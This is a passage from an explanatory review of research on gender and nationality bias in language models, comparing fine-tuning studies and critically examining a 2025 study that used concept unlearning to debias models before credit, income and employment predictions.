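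| What fine-tuning changed | Wrong nationality, all names | Wrong nationality, Asian names | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 12.9% | 27.1% | 36.4 |
| Small added modules (adapters) | 6.7% | 12.8% | 35.1 |
| Last layer only | 4.6% | 11.6% | 32.6 |

ROUGE-L measures how closely a summary's wording matches one written by a person, so the fairer models wrote somewhat worse summaries by this standard.

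BART's associations between names and countries come from pre-training, but fine-tuning probably taught it how freely to add details that aren't in the text. The news summaries used for fine-tuning are known to contain such details, and a model may learn to add them more thoroughly when all its weights are retrained. The model with only its last layer retrained copied longer passages from the source, so it had fewer chances to add details. PEGASUS, another summarisation model, copied even more and made the error in only 4.6% of summaries with Asian names.

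How a developer adapts a model therefore affects how often a bias appears, but the pattern across countries stayed much the same. Intervening during fine-tuning can also reduce bias. *AdvSumm* (2025) used adversarial training to lower BART's error rates for Asian nationalities, although the rates rose slightly for a few pairs of countries.

### What conflicts with the fine-tuning studies

Sivakumar and colleagues asked a different question from studies such as that of Steed and colleagues, although they present their results as a challenge to such work. Steed and colleagues altered the bias in a model, fine-tuned it and found that the fine-tuned model's behavior barely changed. Sivakumar and colleagues compared two measurements of the same unaltered weights. Both results can be right because training on 28 occupation labels teaches a model new uses for gender, while prompting involves no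 such training.

The prompting results contradict the broader claim that bias in a pre-trained model is irrelevant to applications. Steed and colleagues did not make this claim, because upstream bias still helped predict which groups their toxicity classifier treated worse.

Prompting alone may not explain the gap between the correlation of 0.43 that Steed and colleagues found across occupations and the 0.94 or more that Sivakumar and colleagues found. The two studies also used different models, tasks and measures, and Sivakumar and colleagues had no fine-tuned models for comparison. Kaneko and colleagues compared prompting and fine-tuning directly and found a modest difference. X's models were also prompted, but their associations with surnames hardly predicted their decisions. The similarity of the two bias tests may matter as much as the choice between prompting and fine-tuning.

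The researchers disagree mainly about what developers should do. Sivakumar and colleagues recommend making pre-trained models fairer, while Steed and colleagues found that debiasing before fine-tuning achieved little. The correlations can't show whether debiasing the base model would help, and Sivakumar and colleagues say they make no causal claim.

They came close to a causal test by altering ten of Mistral's attention heads, small components that control which words influence one another. Replacing the heads' outputs with average values lowered intrinsic bias from 34.1 to 27.0 and raised accuracy. However, they report only the altered model's intrinsic scores, not how it behaved with the multiple-choice prompts.

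A proper test would debias several copies of a model to different degrees and train other copies on the same amount of unaltered text. Researchers would then prompt every copy to make decisions about people who are identical except for their group, and check accuracy on cases with known answers. If copies with less intrinsic bias also showed smaller gaps between groups, debiasing the base model would be worthwhile for prompted applications. Fine-tuning the same copies on the same decisions would show whether prompting preserves more of the benefit.

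The removable add-on weights that Liu and colleagues trained would suit this design, because researchers could switch the debiasing on and off within one model. Karvonen and Marks showed that an internal edit can narrow gaps in prompted hiring decisions, but they suppressed information about race and gender while the model ran. They did not test whether weakening stereotypes in the weights has the same effect. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) changed the weights, but then fine-tuned the models or used them to supply vectors to a classifier, so the effect on prompted decisions remains an open question.

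## Unlearning stereotypes before decisions on credit, income and employment

Arzaghi and colleagues debiased the weights of three language models to weaken their stereotypes about gender and money, then had the models predict who had a job, a high income or good credit. They conclude, in work first posted in September 2025 and revised in 2026, that debiasing a model first makes its later decisions fairer. Steed and colleagues had found almost no such effect with RoBERTa. The gaps between women and men narrowed in most of the new tests, but by far less than the stereotypes did, and the results on one of the three datasets are too unreliable to support either conclusion.

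### From one prompt to a probability gap

The intrinsic test asks about poverty and wealth, with questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" Each question has two candidate answers, one female and one male. The female answer is the stereotypical one for questions about poverty, and the male answer for questions about wealth. If the model gives the stereotypical answer the probability pₛ and the other answer pₐ, then

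stereotypical share = pₛ / (pₛ + pₐ)

gap = |pₛ − pₐ| / (pₛ + pₐ)

Suppose a model answering the loan question gives "women" a probability of 0.039 and "men" 0.011, with the rest spread over other words. The stereotypical share is 0.039 / 0.05 = 0.78, and the gap is 0.028 / 0.05 = 0.56. These probabilities are made up, but the gap matches Llama-3.1's average of 0.560 on the poverty questions. After debiasing, Llama's average gap was 0.059, which corresponds to probabilities of about 0.0265 for "women" and 0.0235 for "men".

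### Why plain unlearning overshoots

Researchers developed unlearning to make models forget private, copyrighted or harmful text. Arzaghi and colleagues adapted it into fairness-aware concept unlearning, which retrains all the model's weights to minimise a sum of four terms:

L = λ₁L(unlearn) + λ₂L(learn) + λ₃L(gap) + λ₄L(KL)

The λs set the weight of each term. The first term falls as the stereotypical answer becomes less likely, and the second falls as the anti-stereotypical answer becomes more likely. The third penalises the gap between the two. The fourth uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to keep the model's behaviour on unrelated questions close to the original model's.

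Plain unlearning lacks the gap term, which is the only term with its minimum at an even split. The first two terms keep falling until the stereotypical answer has a probability of zero, so in the loan example they would push the share from 0.78 past 0.5 towards 0. The model would then associate unpaid loans with men as strongly as possible.

The table shows the average stereotypical share on the poverty questions.

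| Model | Original | Plain unlearning | With the gap term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 78.0% | 69.5% | 53.0% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 80.7% | 0.0% | 45.4% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 70.9% | 0.8% | 48.6% |

Gemma went from about 81% stereotypical answers to none. In the first version's tests of each term alone, the learning term, which teaches the opposite answer, cut Gemma's share of stereotypical answers from 78.7% to 2.4%, while the unlearning term cut it to 53.7%. The learning term therefore caused most of the overshoot.

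Plain unlearning, by contrast, barely changed Llama's share in those tests, which was originally 69.9%. Giving all four terms equal weight still left it at 60.5%, and only a search over many settings produced the near-even split. Arzaghi and colleagues suspect that stereotypes are harder to isolate in a larger model.

The results for wealth are less consistent. The share of male answers fell from 56.6% to 48.7% in Llama, but rose from 38.0% to 57.5% in Gemma and from 50.6% to 57.2% in Phi. Gemma went from associating wealth with women to associating it, slightly less strongly, with men. By these figures, Phi moved away from an even split. The paper reports that Phi's gap shrank from 0.358 to 0.144, but its own probabilities imply an original gap of 0.012. The first version of *Intrinsic Meets Extrinsic Fairness* has a similar mismatch in its headline figure, a 94.9% reduction in Phi's gap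 on poverty. The revised version corrects the starting value from 0.565 to 0.418, which makes the reduction 93%.

Liu and colleagues saw the same reversal when they trained their add-on weights on StereoSet. They slowed it by including some anti-stereotypical sentences among those the model had to forget. They also swapped the sentences to forget with the sentences to learn when the stereotype score for one kind of bias fell below 50% during training.

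Unlearning still often overshoots. *WarBias* (2026), a benchmark of stereotypes about veterans and internally displaced people, tested two unlearning methods on six models in Ukrainian and English. Stereotype scores on new claims fell in 46 of 48 trials, often to well below 50%, and in one trial from 77.5% to 26.6%. But when the same models had to choose between two people in an ambiguous situation, the share of stereotypical choices never changed by more than 6 percentage points. Unlearning can therefore greatly change the probabilities a model assigns to sentences with little effect on its answers.

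### Significance tests and other benchmarks

Arzaghi and colleagues used a sign test to check whether the intrinsic improvement could be due to chance, comparing the number of prompts on which the gap shrank with the number on which it grew. The p-values were about 4 × 10⁻¹² for Llama, 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ for Gemma and 0.02 for Phi.

Phi's result is surprisingly weak for a model whose average gap fell by 93%. Gemma's p-value requires at least 45 prompts. If Phi answered the same prompts, its p-value implies that the gap shrank on at most about 70% of them. Its average gap is probably so small partly because female preferences on some prompts offset male preferences on others.

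The debiasing also worked on questions from other benchmarks, but less strongly. On BBQ, the gap fell from 0.360 to 0.225 for Llama, from 0.621 to 0.328 for Gemma and from 0.519 to 0.469 for Phi. On CrowS-Pairs, the reductions ranged from 5% for Phi to 31% for Llama. Perplexity changed by less than 1% in all three models, so debiasing did little damage to language modelling.

### Three datasets and two ways to use the model

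The downstream tasks use tables with one row of facts per person. Arzaghi and colleagues turned each row into text stating the person's age, education, gender and other attributes. All three datasets record gender as male or female.

The ACS Employment task is to predict whether someone has a job, using data from the American Community Survey. Arzaghi and colleagues used 22,835 records from Utah in 2018 because 51% of the men and 41% of the women there were employed, a clearer difference than in the full dataset.

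Adult contains 48,842 records from a 1994 American survey, and the task is to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), Adult was the most popular dataset in fairness research, with 118 uses in the articles surveyed. The paper also calls the task contrived and notes that fairness results are very sensitive to the choice of the $50,000 threshold.

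German Credit covers 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975. The task is to predict which borrowers repaid on time.

The researchers froze each model and trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on its vectors. Separately, they fine-tuned each model with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. They averaged every result over three random splits into training and test data.

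### How much fairer the decisions became

The table shows the fine-tuned classifiers before and after debiasing. The equalized odds gap here is the sum of the differences in true and false positive rates.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Employment: Llama | 0.767 → 0.768 | 0.051 → 0.045 | 0.275 → 0.265 |
| ACS Employment: Gemma | 0.766 → 0.766 | 0.047 → 0.039 | 0.258 → 0.244 |
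| ACS Employment: Phi | 0.754 → 0.753 | 0.075 → 0.073 | 0.318 → 0.288 |
| Adult: Llama | 0.838 → 0.838 | 0.308 → 0.303 | 0.300 → 0.280 |
| Adult: Gemma | 0.837 → 0.837 | 0.313 → 0.303 | 0.315 → 0.280 |
| Adult: Phi | 0.800 → 0.808 | 0.342 → 0.331 | 0.399 → 0.362 |
| German Credit: Llama | 0.671 → 0.680 | 0.050 → 0.118 | 0.130 → 0.240 |
| German Credit: Gemma | 0.673 → 0.637 | 0.107 → 0.078 | 0.221 → 0.167 |
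| German Credit: Phi | 0.680 → 0.655 | 0.138 → 0.070 | 0.214 → 0.109 |

Debiasing cut Llama's intrinsic gap by 89%, but on the Adult dataset it cut the equalized odds gap by only 7% and the demographic parity gap by less than 2%. Among 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the classifier would predict a high income for 308 more men than women before debiasing and 303 more after.

Arzaghi and colleagues also measured the difference in accuracy between women and men. With fine-tuned classifiers, the difference grew in four of 27 comparisons. Three of these were on German Credit, and the fourth was an increase of 0.002 for Llama on Adult. With frozen models, the difference grew in three of 27 comparisons, all for Gemma on German Credit.

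The small improvements on the two larger datasets are probably real. The equalized odds gap narrowed in all 12 combinations of model, dataset and setup. If debiasing had no effect and the 12 results were independent, the chance of all 12 narrowing would be 1 in 4,096. The results aren't fully independent, because they share people and debiased models.

Evidence is mixed on how much such gaps vary by chance. *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) found that the fairness scores of older classification methods varied little across random splits of the Adult dataset. But *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) describes work in which changing only the random seed greatly altered the fairness of language models. With only three splits, the direction of the effect is more certain than the size of any single change.

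Some numbers also look like copying errors. After debiasing, Llama and Gemma have identical demographic parity and equalized odds gaps on Adult. Gemma's results on Adult are the same to three decimal places with and without counterfactual data augmentation (CDA).

The revised paper states that the researchers kept the version of each classifier with the highest accuracy on the test data, which makes all the accuracies somewhat too high. They did this for both the original and debiased models, so it doesn't obviously favour debiasing, but it weakens the claim that debiasing doesn't reduce accuracy.

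### What is wrong with the German Credit results

On German Credit, Llama's equalized odds gap nearly doubled after debiasing, while Phi's fell by about half. Neither change means much, because all six fine-tuned classifiers were less accurate than one that always predicts "good", even though the researchers chose the six by their test accuracy. Always predicting "good" is right about 70% of the time, since 700 of the 1,000 loans are good, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019).

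The gender labels are also wrong. According to the repository's corrected documentation, single men share a code with women who are or have been married, so nobody can recover the borrowers' sex from the data. The older documentation, which many fairness studies relied on, assigned each code to one sex. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* advises readers to consider results that use this variable "noisy at best". A classifier can still treat people described as women differently from people described as men, but any gap in its error rates is between two groups that don't correspond to actual women and men.

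The German Credit dataset is too small for stable estimates. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) trained 1,001,000 random forests, a standard type of classifier, on 1,000 random splits of the data and still found high variance in the error rates. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) averaged over many models trained on the corrected version of the dataset and found error rates close to equal across groups without any debiasing, so there may be little real gap to remove.

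### Adding CDA or self-debiasing

Arzaghi and colleagues compared unlearning with two methods that act on the task. For CDA, they added a copy of each training record with the gender switched. The table shows the demographic parity gap on ACS Employment.

| Setup and model | No debiasing | CDA | Unlearning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen: Llama | 0.084 | 0.080 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| Frozen: Gemma | 0.071 | 0.061 | 0.054 | 0.014 |
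| Frozen: Phi | 0.075 | 0.073 | 0.063 | 0.016 |
| Fine-tuned: Llama | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.045 | 0.050 |
| Fine-tuned: Gemma | 0.047 | 0.043 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| Fine-tuned: Phi | 0.075 | 0.074 | 0.073 | 0.074 |

Unlearning alone did slightly better than CDA alone in every row. Combining them nearly eliminated the gap in frozen models and raised accuracy by one to two percentage points. This is the largest downstream improvement in the study and also the hardest to explain. In Llama, CDA alone narrowed the gap by 0.004 and unlearning alone by 0.013, but together they narrowed it by 0.070. Combining them brought no extra benefit in the fine-tuned models.

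Even a perfect classifier would have a gap of about 0.10 on these data, so a gap near zero isn't necessarily the right target. But in the frozen models, the combination also lowered the equalized odds gap, for example from 0.268 to 0.167 in Llama.

On German Credit, CDA lowered the accuracy of the frozen models from about 80% to between 70% and 74%, barely better than always predicting "good". The fairness gaps may be smaller with CDA because the classifiers give nearly everyone the same prediction.

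The other method, self-debiasing by re-prompting, comes from *Self-Debiasing Large Language Models*. After the model answers, the user tells it to "remove bias from your answer by answering the question again". Unlike Self-Debias, Schick and colleagues' 2021 method, re-prompting works with any chatbot. On 15,556 ambiguous BBQ questions, it lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias score from 0.136 to 0.023, where zero is ideal. It corrected 19.5% of the answers and changed 4.5% from right to wrong.

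Re-prompting failed on the decision tasks when Arzaghi and colleagues tried it with models they had not fine-tuned. Llama's accuracy fell from 65.6% to 34.4% on ACS Employment and from 68.6% to 31.2% on German Credit, but rose from 32.1% to 67.9% on Adult. Each pair adds up to about 100%, as it would if the model had reversed almost every answer. BBQ lets a model replace a biased answer with "can't be determined", but these tasks have only two options, and Llama probably treated the second prompt as a sign that its first answer was wrong. The size of the gaps between women and men hardly changed, because reversing every decision does not affect it.

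Arzaghi and colleagues therefore applied re-prompting after fine-tuning. They report that combining unlearning with task-level methods improved fairness further, and that CDA was the most useful addition.

### What could explain the different result

One likely reason for the positive result is that the removed stereotypes were related to the decisions. Arzaghi and colleagues removed associations between gender and poverty, and added questions about income and employment to resemble the later tasks. This kind of match also mattered in Katô and Miyao's experiments with word embeddings. By contrast, Steed and colleagues used SentenceDebias, which isn't aimed at any particular task.

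The input also stated each person's gender, so a model that links "female" with poverty can apply that link directly. Steed and colleagues deleted pronouns from the biographies, so their classifier had to rely on indirect clues to gender, and debiasing may not have changed how it used them. The new result may therefore not hold for applications that infer gender from names or writing style.

Neither setup overwrote the debiased weights, whereas Steed and colleagues let fine-tuning change all of RoBERTa's weights. They also used hundreds of thousands of biographies as task data, while these two setups used at most 48,842 records. But leaving the weights alone isn't enough to preserve debiasing, because retraining just a linear classifier undid most of LEACE's improvement on the biographies.

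The three models are also much larger than RoBERTa, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and had already been trained to follow instructions. They are still small by 2026 standards, and Llama's resistance to plain unlearning suggests that larger models may be harder to debias.

Part of the disagreement may come from the small size of the effect. The correlations that Steed and colleagues relied on would not reveal a uniform 7% reduction in the gaps, and even MABEL narrowed the gap on the biographies by only 8%. An effect of that size is compatible with both sets of results.

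The extra training itself could also have contributed, as it did in the hate speech experiments of Jin and colleagues. Arzaghi and colleagues did not train a control copy of each model for the same time on financial questions with no gender content, so their experiment can't separate the effect of removing stereotypes from other effects of the training.
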